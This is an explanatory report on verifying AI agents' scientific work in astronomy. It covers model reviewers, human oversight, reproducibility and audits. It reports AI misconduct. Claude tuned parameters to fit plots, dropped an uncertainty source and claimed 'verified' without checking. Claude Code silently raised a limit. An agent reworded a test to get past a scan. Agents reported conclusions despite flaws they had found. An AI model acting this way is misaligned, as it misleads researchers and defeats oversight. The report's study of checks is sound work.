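A second language model can look for problems that no fixed rule covers. In auto_research, each new analysis program must pass seven automatic checks, such as running its tests twice and scanning the text for phrases that often accompany invented results. A second model, from a different company than the model that wrote the program, then reviews the code.

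Zhou measured how well this works by planting 65 defects in the toolkit. The reviewer was GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Planted defect | Number | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by the reviewer | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the program's tests expose | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
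| Hidden limit, such as a plausible fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect designed to get past the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |

The automatic checks stopped just over a quarter of the defects. A flipped sign or a mix-up of degrees and radians got through whenever the program's own tests did not cover it. The scan for suspicious phrases is also easy to avoid. In one session, it rejected an agent's test that used made-up tables because the text contained the word "synthetic". The agent reworded the text, and the test passed the scan. Made-up tables are a reasonable way to test a program, but an agent could disguise a fabrication just as easily.

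The reviewing agent did far better, but it also rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect, although most of its objections to them named real weaknesses. It named the planted defect in 44 of its 46 correct rejections, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything. Eleven of the defects were copies of mistakes it had objected to in earlier work, so its catch rate for unfamiliar mistakes may be lower.

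The results depend heavily on which model does the reviewing. Eight models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and the three that caught the most also raised the most false alarms. A model's verdict can also change when it reviews the same work again. GPT-5.6 Sol missed only one defect, and rejected it when Zhou submitted it again.

None of this shows whether a reviewer finds the mistakes that another model makes on its own. A planted sign error may not be the kind of error that two models share. To measure independence, researchers would need to collect errors that agents made on their own and count how often reviewers from the same company and from other companies miss them. The closest evidence comes from five trials in which one company's models both wrote and reviewed the code. The reviewer rejected an average of 2.8 submissions per trial, at least as many as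 when other models wrote the code. That gives no sign of leniency, but five trials are few, and a reviewer can reject code without finding the important error.

The other evidence is mixed. The companion pipeline for IXPE data analysed the same 29 observations as auto_research, and its reviewing agent flagged that the strong correlation with hardness might have come from mixing different sources. But the review agents for spectroxide missed a remaining error, and a vote among White's six misled runs would also have unanimously chosen the wrong equilibrium value.

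Repeating an analysis can still warn astronomers of a problem. White's agents split evenly over whether gravity holds the filaments together, so an astronomer who saw their results would know that something in the analysis was unsettled. A single run would have given a confident yes or no.

Finding a flaw doesn't help if the agent can ignore it. Zhou cites a study by Fei and colleagues of 800 agent runs on tasks from published papers. In 82.5% of the analyses, the agent found a flaw when it reviewed its own work and then reported the same conclusion anyway. In auto_research, an agent can't ignore the reviewer, because a rejected program never enters the toolkit. This strictness can leave an analysis incomplete. In one attempt at the Cygnus X-1 analysis, the reviewer rejected five versions of a new program in a row, for problems such as reusing outdated files, and the final report listed six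 of the 14 quantities as not measured.

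## What does human review catch, and what does it cost?

People can catch mistakes that no fixed rule covers, but few have recorded how long it takes them. The particle physicist Matthew Schwartz did so in *Vibe physics* (2026), a post on Anthropic's website that describes how he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a complete theory paper in the last two weeks of December 2025.

### Two weeks with Claude

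Schwartz had Claude work on a physics problem that he was confident he could solve himself. It concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide at high energy. The usual approximations give meaningless results at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there. He gave Claude only written instructions, and he didn't edit any files or supply his own calculations.

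Claude had a professional-looking 20-page draft after three days, but when Schwartz read it, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. After a couple more days of corrections, he asked Claude to check again, and it found nothing wrong. But the uncertainty band in one plot looked too good. Schwartz had asked for three sources of uncertainty, and Claude had dropped one because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer.

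The worst error was in the formula that the whole paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz missed the error at first. He needed hours to confirm that it was wrong, but Claude fixed it after a short instruction. Claude also didn't know which standard tests to choose, and more bugs turned up when Schwartz told it which ones to run. A test that might take a student two weeks took Claude about five minutes.

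Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. GPT and Claude caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. But all three models missed some terms in a few places, so he couldn't rely on their agreement.

Schwartz estimates that he spent 50 to 60 hours overseeing the project, which produced 110 drafts and 51,248 messages. That is about 15 messages for every minute of his time, so he can't have read most of them.

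He writes that such a paper usually takes a year, but that figure is for a project with a second-year graduate student, which he estimates would have taken one to two years. He estimates that he would have needed three to five months working alone, roughly 6 to 11 times as long as he took with Claude. These are one expert's guesses about hypothetical projects, published on the website of the company that sells the model. But his rules probably made the supervision slower than necessary, since he could have fixed some mistakes himself. A physicist who knew the subject less well would have needed longer and might never have found the wrong formula.

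### Garraffo's black hole and Sutter's voids

The problem with the paper on rotating black holes that Claude wrote for Cecilia Garraffo was instead that it contained nothing new, which is hard to detect by checking its numbers. Sokol reports that Garraffo had worked on alternative theories of gravity early in her career, which probably helped her recognise the ideas. She had also trained a neural network to solve the same equations approximately, so if Claude had found an exact formula, she could have tested it against the network's output.

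Programs are not yet a good substitute for that kind of knowledge. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, automatic novelty checks tested in 2026 often gave the right verdict for weak reasons, and they missed earlier work that was scattered or not indexed.

The astrophysicist Paul Sutter missed his own error. In *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (2026), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, he describes showing his collaborators a new version of his program VIDE in February 2026. VIDE finds cosmic voids, the vast empty regions between galaxies. Coding agents had rewritten the program's core, made the plots and drafted the commentary. The new version was ten times faster and could handle surveys a hundred times larger.

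The program mishandled the edges of a survey. A catalogue lists no galaxies beyond the survey's edge, even if galaxies exist there, so a void finder must not treat that region as a void. Sutter doesn't explain exactly what his code did wrong, but he calls the error subtle and says everything that depended on it was wrong too. Ten minutes into the talk, a collaborator asked about the edges. Sutter answered easily and saw the problem only when the collaborator asked again and pointed at it.

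Sutter had worked on the update for weeks without doubting it. Whenever he checked the agents' reasoning, they answered without hesitation. He now thinks a couple of hours of testing would have revealed the error. That seems realistic for this kind of program, because he could have cut a small survey out of a large simulation and compared the voids near the new edges with those in the full simulation. But his estimate may be optimistic, since he made it after he knew where to look.

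*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that an analysis which looks correct but contains a subtle error may be more dangerous than no analysis, because people trust it without good reason.

Research on how people check AI output may explain why Sutter missed the problem. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study by Gu and colleagues, who watched 22 professional analysts check analyses by an AI. The analysts first looked at what the AI had done, and didn't ask whether the result made sense until something looked off. Nothing had looked off to Sutter. Other experiments cited there found that an AI's explanations can make people rely on it more, whether or not it is right. People rely on it less if they have to think about the task before they see its answer, but that takes more effort.

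### 144 simulated researchers

In *AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists*, Huang (2026) tried to find out when careful checking is worth the large amount of time it takes, using a simulation with no human participants. Huang created 144 simulated researchers by giving a language model descriptions of their career stage, familiarity with AI and willingness to check its output. They worked on 2,592 tasks, such as rewriting a request for telescope time or finding out why a program matched objects within 2 arcseconds instead of 2 arcminutes.

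Each simulated researcher did each of its tasks five times, once alone and once with each of four habits of using AI:

- Cautious use treats the AI's answer as a draft and checks the key claims independently.
- Heavy checking also repeats derivations, arithmetic and units, and goes through code line by line.
- Light checking allows at most a quick look.
- Overtrusting use changes the draft only if an error is obvious.

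The simulated researchers never received a draft from an AI assistant. Huang prompted the model to behave as if it had one. The researcher who worked "alone" was also a language model, so the study compares five prompts and has no baseline of a person working without AI.

Another copy of the model judged the answers. The overall score was

U = 0.55 S + 0.25 C − 0.35 F + 0.10 (0.5 − D) + 0.05 B

where S is the quality of the answer from 0 to 1, and D is the difficulty of the task. C is 1 if the researcher finished the task, and F is 1 if the answer was a catastrophic failure, such as a fabrication. B is a bonus for speed. It is 0 for working alone, 0.03 for heavy checking, 0.08 for cautious use, 0.10 for light checking and 0.12 for overtrusting use. Huang set these values in advance and did not measure anyone's speed.

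The bonus is small, but so are the effects. In the main run, which used the small model Qwen3 8B, cautious use raised the average score by 0.0017 compared with working alone. The bonus for cautious use contributes 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004, so without it the score would have fallen by 0.0023. Neither number is clearly different from zero. The differences between types of task are larger:

| Type of task | Change in score with cautious use | Change without the speed bonus |
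|---|---|---|
| Creative problem solving | +0.047 | +0.043 |
| Critique of a claim | +0.016 | +0.012 |
| Extracting and summarising information | +0.014 | +0.010 |
| Debugging code | +0.013 | +0.009 |
| Writing and editing | +0.004 | 0.000 |
| Derivations | −0.083 | −0.087 |

Catastrophic failures became 1.1 percentage points more common overall and 6.5 points more common in derivations, which account for nearly all of the increase. One derivation task was to compare a black hole's brightness with the theoretical limit for its mass. An error in the powers of ten can make the answer wrong by a large factor while the text still sounds competent.

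Huang then repeated everything with another small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, and kept Qwen as the judge. This changed the main result. Heavy checking, which had slightly lowered the score with Qwen, was the best habit with DeepSeek, raising the score by 0.028, far more than its speed bonus of 0.0015. It also made catastrophic failures 0.9 percentage points less common, whereas with Qwen it had made them 2.5 points more common. All four habits now improved derivations.

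A result that differs this much between two small models is a poor guide to how astronomers should work. Both models are also much weaker than the ones astronomers use, and Huang turned off their extended reasoning. Each model wrote its answer and its notes on checking in a single reply, so it could not run code or look anything up. Huang says the study tests how working habits interact with models and warns against reading it as an estimate of human productivity.

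### Steering, monitoring and auditing

*The Oversight Fallacy* (July 2026), a report by Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh distinguish three forms of oversight. Steering means giving the agent instructions and limits before it starts. Monitoring means watching it work and stepping in if necessary. Auditing means reviewing the output and records afterwards.

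Whoever steers the agent has to decide how much of the method to specify. A short prompt leaves the agent to guess what the scientists want, while a detailed one takes them longer to write and may leave little for the agent to do. The laboratory's supervisor worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run.

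Agents don't always follow their instructions. Schwartz gave Claude standing instructions to show each calculation or say "I don't know". He found that such instructions helped a little, but Claude still wrote "verified" when it hadn't checked.

Monitoring is easier when scientists know what a correct result should look like. In one of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to work out from video whether a fruit fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. The legs should alternate when the fly walks, so if the plot shows otherwise, something has already gone wrong.

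Reviewers can't catch every mistake by looking at the plot. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The legs still alternate, so the plot looks right. In astronomy, the same error could give every galaxy in a table the redshift from an adjacent row.

Passi and Singh present this as an example of monitoring, but the team didn't watch the agents continuously, so it is better evidence for making informative plots than for watching an agent live. Nguyen did step in during the work on CLAX-PT, and this helped because a physicist could name the missing concept.

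Auditing can reveal that an agent got the right answer by the wrong method. In another task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average over the group. The agent's numbers were close enough to pass the test, but the records showed that it had used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. With different flies, the same program could have given a wrong answer.

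Reading such records is slow. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five agents, which had to find the two US presidents whose birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. An analysis of telescope data would usually produce far more text. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

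Passi and Singh conclude that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. A pause button only helps users who can tell what the agent has done and when to stop it. They want companies to make each part of an output easier to trace to the steps behind it, and institutions to give reviewers enough time and authority. They also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. That fits Sutter's experience. But the fieldwork took place in a laboratory whose job is to test agents, and the report doesn't measure how many errors reviewers missed or how many hours they spent.

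*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (Allen Institute for AI, November 2026) summarises interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists about what they would want to check. They raised concerns about validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Many would gladly hand over data processing, coding and administrative work. Several said they check an AI's answers against the original publications. Researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it used the method they asked for and which files it opened, but they cannot learn this from the final answer.

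The interviewees came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, and Ai2 develops research agents itself. Only 17 people were interviewed, so the interviews can show which concerns exist but not how common they are.

### What nobody has measured in astronomy

No published study seems to have measured how long astronomers take to check an agent's work or how many of its errors they miss, though a few come close. In *AI Agents as a Research Team*, Gebran and Bentley (2026) describe supervising a team of AI agents, built on xAI's Grok, that worked on a neural network for predicting stellar spectra. In one serious mistake, an evaluation rescaled the data differently from the training, which gave an average error of 0.024 instead of 0.0037. The agents caught the mistake themselves, and the humans decided which figure to report.

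Gebran and Bentley estimate that the work took less than a week, but they didn't record their own hours or compare the agents with a human team. Their account also relies on a summary that one of the agents wrote afterwards.

The seven students in *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* typically used language models for 5 to 10 hours in the autumn of 2025, and about half thought this saved them time. They didn't record how many of those hours they spent checking the output. About 20% of the time, the models returned false citations, links or summaries, so students had to look up the sources by hand. When one student asked for measurement errors that nobody had published, the model often made up errors equal to 10% of the measured value.

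Another student's simulation of a passing clump of dark matter kept giving impossible results, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini could find the cause. The student traced part of the problem to the Milky Way's gravity, for which the models had mixed parameters from two papers. But ChatGPT also caught a human's mistake. It identified a wrong equation in the code by examining a plot of how a triple star system's energy and angular momentum changed.

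Anyone can find some errors in AI-generated references by looking up the papers. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, collected 701 references from three AI systems of mid-2025 for eight research projects. Of these, 3% were invented and 64% were real papers with at least one wrong detail, such as the year or the link. Judging relevance took experts, who rejected about half of Gemini's references and one in eight from ChatGPT Deep Research. The researchers repeated one project with the newer ChatGPT Pro 5.5 and found no invented papers or wrong details, so checking for these errors may soon take much less time.

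In the companion study, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), four experienced researchers rated 32 one-page research plans without knowing who had written them. They gave the human and AI plans almost the same average score, about 3.5 out of 5, but two AI reviewers scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human ones. This difference is a good reason to keep people on review panels. However, nobody planted errors in the plans or carried the plans out, so the scores don't show whether the human reviewers would have noticed a plan that couldn't work.

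The closest measurement of who catches which errors comes from laboratory X-ray experiments. According to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the human on the team detected 12% of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The human often found problems that required scientific judgement, mainly by looking at plots, while the agents relied more on code and logs. The agents also corrected the human, who had given them the wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

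The agents caught many of their own errors, so these percentages don't mean that the human overlooked all the rest. The percentages also leave out any errors that nobody found, though an astronomer would most like to know how many of those there were.

*Collider-Bench* (2026) reports a similar division of work in particle physics. Claude Code wrote most of the analysis code, while a physicist chose the definitions and normalisations and decided whether a discrepancy came from the detector model or a bug.

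Trials with planted errors can measure what reviewers miss. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites trials of ordinary peer review in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses in a manuscript, and training helped little. In the earlier example of a 20-step analysis, about one run in three contained an error. A reviewer who caught a third of the errors would lower that only to about one in four. An astronomer with the code and enough time might do much better, but nobody has tested this.

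Such a test would not be hard to set up. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers searched an agent-written paper for 36 planted errors. One group could question auditing agents, and another worked without AI tools. Astronomers could run the same experiment on a telescope pipeline and record each reviewer's hours, which would show how many more errors reviewers find with more time.

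## Can referees and readers verify a paper made with agents?

Referees usually work from the manuscript alone, so they have little chance of finding a bug in the code behind it. This was a problem before agents. Scientific American's *Physicist says splashy new cosmology study made 'elemental' mistake* describes such a bug in a cosmology paper in Nature, apparently with no AI involved. The physicist Till Sawala, who wrote a rebuttal, wasn't sure he would have caught the mistake as a referee, because referees are usually experts in only some parts of a paper. Daniel Eisenstein of Harvard said such a bug could easily go unnoticed for a long time, and he doubted a referee should have caught it.

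Agents add errors that a referee can't detect from the manuscript alone. In the *Into the Unknown* test, 90 of 135 papers did not match their code. The judge could see this because it had the code and the logs, which a referee normally doesn't get.

*Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell 2026), a set of slides for an August 2026 talk, separates four things that peer review judges: whether a result is correct, reproducible, novel and significant. A result is reproducible if others can inspect the evidence and rebuild it, but that doesn't make it correct. For example, anyone who ran the same program on the same table would get CMBAgent's Hubble constant of 69.99 again. But an outsider who has the program and the table can at least find out where the number came from.

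### What an outsider needs

| What the authors should release | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact data files and their version | Union3 and Union3.1 give different evidence for changing dark energy |
| The code behind the final numbers and plots | The paper may describe a different analysis |
| The version of every software package | SNANA gives different supernova distances before and after the dust-law fix |
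| The model and the agent software around it | Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with one agent program and 78% with another on the same test |
| The prompts, including standing instructions | CMBAgent fitted H₀ because the prompt told it to |
| The log of steps, including failed runs | Claude Code raised a limit from 7 to 8 without telling the user |

Data, code and software versions matter for any paper that relies on computation. With an agent, the prompts and the log matter too, because the agent makes choices that a researcher would have made. A reader can ask a researcher why they cut the sample at a certain brightness. If an agent made the cut, the researcher may not know about it, and the log may be the only record of it.

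The log should include failed and abandoned runs because they affect how readers should interpret the successful one. In Zhou's X-ray analysis, a promising signal looked much weaker once the agents allowed for all the stretches of data they had searched. A reader who saw only the successful search could not have made that correction.

Schwartz's paper alone took more than 51,000 messages, so no referee will read a whole log. A referee could instead pick a few important numbers and trace each one to the run that produced it, much as automatic provenance checks do inside a pipeline.

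Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, give an unusually full account of their materials. They count certain words in a large collection of astronomy papers, and they release their code, the word counts for each paper, the word lists and the results of every version of their fit. They also list the decisions they made by hand. Anyone can repeat the statistical fit, but checking the word counts requires the papers' full text, which is available only on request. Saad and Ting state that they used Claude Code to develop the code and Claude Opus 5 to edit the prose. Their description of the release doesn't mention prompts or session logs. This omission matters less than missing code would, because readers can check what the code does without seeing the prompts.

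### Rerunning the code and rerunning the agent

Once an agent has written and saved a program, rerunning it requires no AI. With the same data, software versions and random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random draws), the program should give the same numbers apart from small rounding differences. Rerunning the code would expose many fabrications. Denario's peptide paper would have failed this check at once because its code lacked the solver that the paper described.

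Rerunning the agent means giving a model the original prompt and letting it do the work again. A language model's output is normally partly random, so the agent may make different decisions the second time. Suppose, for illustration, that an analysis involves 20 decisions and the agent has a 95% chance of repeating each one. It would repeat all 20 about 36% of the time.

Even small differences in method can change the answer, as they did for the old stars near the centre of our Galaxy. So if a second run disagrees with the first, that doesn't show which one is wrong, and two runs that agree may share a mistake.

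The model may also be unavailable. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", October 2026). They returned on 1 July. During those 19 days, a referee could not have used either model to repeat an agent's work, though any program the agent had already saved would still have run. Companies also retire old models permanently.

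Some pipelines need a language model every time they run. Egent, the program for measuring stellar lines, sends a plot to GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini whenever a fit looks poor. If the researchers save every reply, an outsider can feed them back into the program and recover the published line strengths without the model. But nobody can measure a new star in exactly the same way once the model is no longer available. Researchers can avoid this by using a model whose files they can download and archive, if it is good enough for the task.

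### Counting language-model help in astronomy papers

Nobody has measured how many astronomy papers rely on analysis by agents. Saad and Ting measured the use of language models to help with writing, which is easier to detect. They counted 38 words that these models favour, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", in 207,111 papers that astronomers posted on arXiv, a public server for research papers, between January 2015 and June 2026.

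Their model expects a paper of a given length, subject and date to contain a certain number of these marker words if its authors had no help. This is the background. In a paper written with help, the expected number is E times as high. If a share π of all papers had help, the average rate of marker words, as a multiple of the background, is

R = 1 + π(E − 1)

An average of R = 1.8 could mean that 80% of papers were written with a language model's help and used marker words at twice the background rate, or that 20% had help and used them at five times that rate. To tell these cases apart, Saad and Ting used 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a language model as examples of writing with help, and papers from before 2020 as examples of writing without it. The 392 papers contain marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the background rate.

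The method depends on the disclosed papers. When Saad and Ting left them out and counted neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift" instead, the model classed 57% of papers as assisted, although there is no reason to expect language models to use those words more often than people do.

Including those that disclosed it, an estimated 20% of papers had language-model help in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. The 95% interval for 2025 is 46% to 62%, but it covers only statistical uncertainty. The estimate also depends on how often astronomers would use these words today if language models didn't exist, which nobody can observe. The words were already becoming more common before 2020, and the 54% is based on the assumption that this rise would have continued. Assuming instead that it would have stopped in 2020 raises the estimate by up to 26 percentage points.

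The result also depends on whether authors who disclose their use write like those who don't disclose it. The 2025 estimate rises by 22 points if the disclosing authors use marker words twice as heavily as the others, and falls by 4 points if they use them half as heavily. The lowest estimate from any version of the analysis is 36%.

Saad and Ting also ran an injection test, adding marker words to a known share of real papers from before 2020. When the altered papers used these words at 2.5 times the background rate or more, the method estimated their share to within two or three percentage points. But the test gave the method the correct background rate, so it did not check the assumption about that rate, which matters most.

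The 87% for 2026 is less certain than the 54% for 2025. The paper reports that marker words appear in assisted writing in 2026 at only 1.5 times the background rate, but at about 2.5 times that rate across all papers. An average over assisted and unassisted papers can't be higher than the figure for assisted ones, so the two numbers conflict unless they use different baselines. The paper also reports a rate of about 3 times the background for 2026 papers that disclosed AI use. With that rate, the formula gives (2.5 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 75%.

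The paper makes another confusing comparison in its list of checks, where it says that one check "lowers" the 2025 estimate from 54% to 56%. The 56% seems to come from a faster approximation that gives 67% for the main analysis, so the check does lower the estimate, from 67% to 56%.

*What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a blog post by an editor of the Open Journal of Astrophysics, objects that the analysis seems to attribute every change in vocabulary since late 2022 to language models, although language was changing long before then. The main estimate allows for gradual change by continuing the earlier trend, but it can't allow for a trend that sped up for some unrelated reason. The post suggests comparing 2006–2010 with 2011–2015 to see whether similar changes happened then. This would be a useful test of how well the vocabulary of one period predicts that of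 the next.

### Writing help is not automated analysis

The 54%, even if exactly right, measures how many astronomy papers were written with help from a language model, not how many used agents to analyse data. Saad and Ting count a paper as assisted even if a language model only corrected the grammar of one section. Nearly all the disclosures they found mention only grammar, clarity or language editing. Their method also misses papers in which an agent did the whole analysis and a person wrote it up without help.

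Few authors disclose even that a language model helped with their writing. In 2025, only 0.81% of papers contained a disclosure, and there was about one disclosure for every 66 papers that showed signs of a language model. Saad and Ting checked 150 papers from 2024 to 2026 in which their search had found no disclosure, and none contained one. They conclude that nearly all papers without a detected disclosure do lack one.

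A sample of 150 is too small to support the exact ratio. It can't rule out missed disclosures in up to about 2% of papers, more than twice the share in which disclosures were found. The true share could therefore be almost 3%, or about one disclosure for every 19 papers with signs of a model, which would still be a large gap.

### More submissions and few ways to check them

Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals, told Sokol that submissions have surged since language models became popular, which makes it harder to find referees. The increase from established astronomers has mostly levelled off, but submissions from outside the known community keep increasing. The editors have traditionally sent personal feedback to everyone who submits a paper. Some of the correspondence is now so strange that Vishniac suspects he is writing to agents. He fears that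 low-quality papers could "strangle the system" and that journals will have to turn papers away more or less arbitrarily.

The Open Journal of Astrophysics has the same problem. According to telescoper, much of the increase there consists of papers that look plausible but are scientifically flawed, written quickly by people who don't know the subject. The blogger doesn't object to competent scientists using language models to work faster. Neither editor gives figures, so it's hard to tell how much of the growth comes from AI or how many of the extra papers are wrong.

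A paper produced by an AI system may be able to pass peer review. In April 2026, a 20-year-old working alone in Chennai, India, wrote in a blog post that his automated system had conceived, carried out and written up a study of a distant source of radio signals. Sokol reports that, according to the post, one of the American Astronomical Society's journals accepted the paper in March and later rejected it because he had not disclosed the nature of its AI use. The account comes from the author alone. If it is accurate, the paper passed review before the journal knew how it was made, and the journal did not cite a scientific error when it rejected the paper. It is still unclear whether the result is correct.

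Rules on AI use mostly deal with disclosure and authorship. In January 2023, arXiv told authors to report significant use of text-generating AI as they would report other tools. It also said that an AI tool can't be an author and that the human authors are fully responsible for everything in the paper, however it was produced. Oxford University Press, which publishes *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, also ruled out AI authors. It asked for disclosure in the cover letter and in the paper, including when AI had helped write code or process data. These rules make clear who is responsible for an error, but a referee still needs the code and the log to find one.

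Journals also can't rely on detecting undisclosed AI use. Saad and Ting estimate that words typical of AI writing, such as "delve", appeared in AI-assisted text at 3.5 times the background rate in 2023 and 1.5 times in 2026, partly because authors now avoid them. Saad and Ting argue that enforcement can't succeed, but that more authors would disclose their AI use if it carried no stigma, since most of it is editing that journals already allow.

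That is reasonable for editing, but it would do little to help a referee who needs to know whether an agent chose the priors or removed data. A disclosure that the authors used Claude could mean that it corrected the grammar or that it ran the whole analysis. Journals could ask about editing and analysis separately, and require the code and the log only when an agent did part of the analysis. Some authors would still give incomplete answers. In telescoper's experience, those who disclose their use of language models understate it.

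### The claim of 872 major errors

AI can also help with checking. For example, a referee's AI review found defects in *spectroxide*. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that agents are good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases.

In November 2026, the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced a much larger audit. He said he had used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers, most of them still uncorrected. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers at the NSF-Simons Institute for Cosmic Origins, replied in *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett 2026) that many of the reported errors were the AI's own mistakes.

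Handmer's project indexed about 150,000 papers and screened 50,269 of them for problems such as chatbot phrases, copied text, retractions and leftover notes like "TODO". The screening found very little. The 872 alleged errors come from a closer look at only 659 papers, which were the 200 most cited and 459 added later. That is about 1.3% of the papers screened, with an average of 1.3 alleged errors each.

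Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at "a few" of the claims, according to Durrett, choosing papers he already knew. The first claim concerns a 2015 paper that simulated how the amount of heavy elements in galaxies depends on galaxy mass and changes over time. Astronomers estimate this amount from the brightness of certain spectral lines, using conversion formulas called calibrations, which can give quite different results. According to the audit, the simulations match the observations only because the comparison mixes calibrations.

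Torrey thought it was perhaps generous to say that the simulations matched the observations, but the paper had evidence for it, and he wrote that it was not an error, "let alone a moderate one". His wording suggests that the audit had graded it as moderate, even though the announcement called all 872 major. He also found the audit's proposed correction barely readable and too dependent on a single calibration, a reliance that astronomers generally avoid. Torrey co-authored one of the papers that the audit lists as criticising the 2015 claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it.

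The fourth claim, which is more clear-cut, concerns a 2018 paper on how to add supernova explosions to simulations of galaxies. An explosion that pushes equally in all directions should add no net momentum to the surrounding gas. The audit alleges that the method breaks this rule because it boosts the push on each neighbouring parcel of gas separately, to account for effects too small for the simulation to resolve.

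The concern makes sense in principle. If two parcels on opposite sides receive pushes of +1 and −1, and the method boosts them by factors of 3 and 2, the total is +1 instead of 0. Whether this is an error in the paper depends on how the paper calculates the boosts and whether it claims that the pushes still cancel exactly afterwards. An expert can settle both points with the equations and a short test, but the first claim depends partly on how close a match has to be.

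A few checks can't show how many of the 872 claims are wrong, especially when the expert chose papers he knew. Even if Torrey had drawn five claims at random and found all five false, up to 45% of the list could still be correct at 95% confidence, which would mean about 390 real errors. Durrett's post shows that the headline number is unreliable, but not that the audit found nothing useful. Handmer may have replied on X, where he announced the audit, but no reply seems to have been reported elsewhere.

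### How to test an AI auditor

An auditor needs separate scores for recall, the share of real errors it finds, and precision, the share of its objections that are right.

Recall has improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on economics papers that evaluate public policies. Eighteen months earlier, the best models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 they found about five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The 99% comes from a test set with one error per paper, and the precision test used an earlier model, Codex 5.5.

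A checker can find most of the errors in a paper and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose a paper makes 200 claims, two of them wrong, and a checker flags both but also flags 2% of the correct ones. That adds about four false alarms, so only about a third of the flagged claims are wrong. The fraction is even lower for papers with fewer errors, which may include highly cited papers by careful teams.

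In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts checked 316 possible mistakes that a GPT-5 system had identified in published papers and confirmed 83.2% of them. The researchers then ran the system on 2,500 machine-learning papers, where it identified an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper, or about 3.9 if the same share is real. The system looked only for objective mistakes and did not judge novelty, significance or clarity. Whether simulations match observations well enough is harder to classify as an objective question or a judgement.

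Mathematics offers some of the clearest cases, because a mathematician can often check a suspected error in a proof directly. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in a calculation he had long doubted, from his own 2023 paper. This result is encouraging, but with so few cases, the true share of flagged mistakes that are real could be as low as 55%.

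Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports on an AI-assisted audit of biomedical references. In it, Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, says that confidence in such an audit depends less on its headline number than on how its developers designed and validated the system. The developers had validated this one on 500 records, but she still wanted many more details about the methods.

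Astronomers could test Handmer's list in the same way. By checking 100 of the 872 claims, chosen at random, they could estimate the share of real errors to within about 10 percentage points. They should separate disputes over wording from mistakes that change a result, and give the original authors a chance to respond. At two hours per claim, the checking would take one person about five weeks. Someone who publishes hundreds of accusations should arrange this check first, because otherwise the work falls to the accused authors and to volunteers like Torrey.

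## Should astronomers hand research over to agents at all?

Some astronomers would object to agents even if every result were right, because they think doing the research matters as much as the result. Much of the debate in 2026 responds to *Why do we do astrophysics?* (2026), by David Hogg of New York University. According to Sokol, Hogg began thinking about the question after the talk at which Matthew Daunt watched Denario generate papers. The speaker told the audience, mostly graduate students, that with such tools nobody needs graduate students any more. Daunt told Hogg "I'm not cattle" when they met right afterwards.

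### People as the purpose of research

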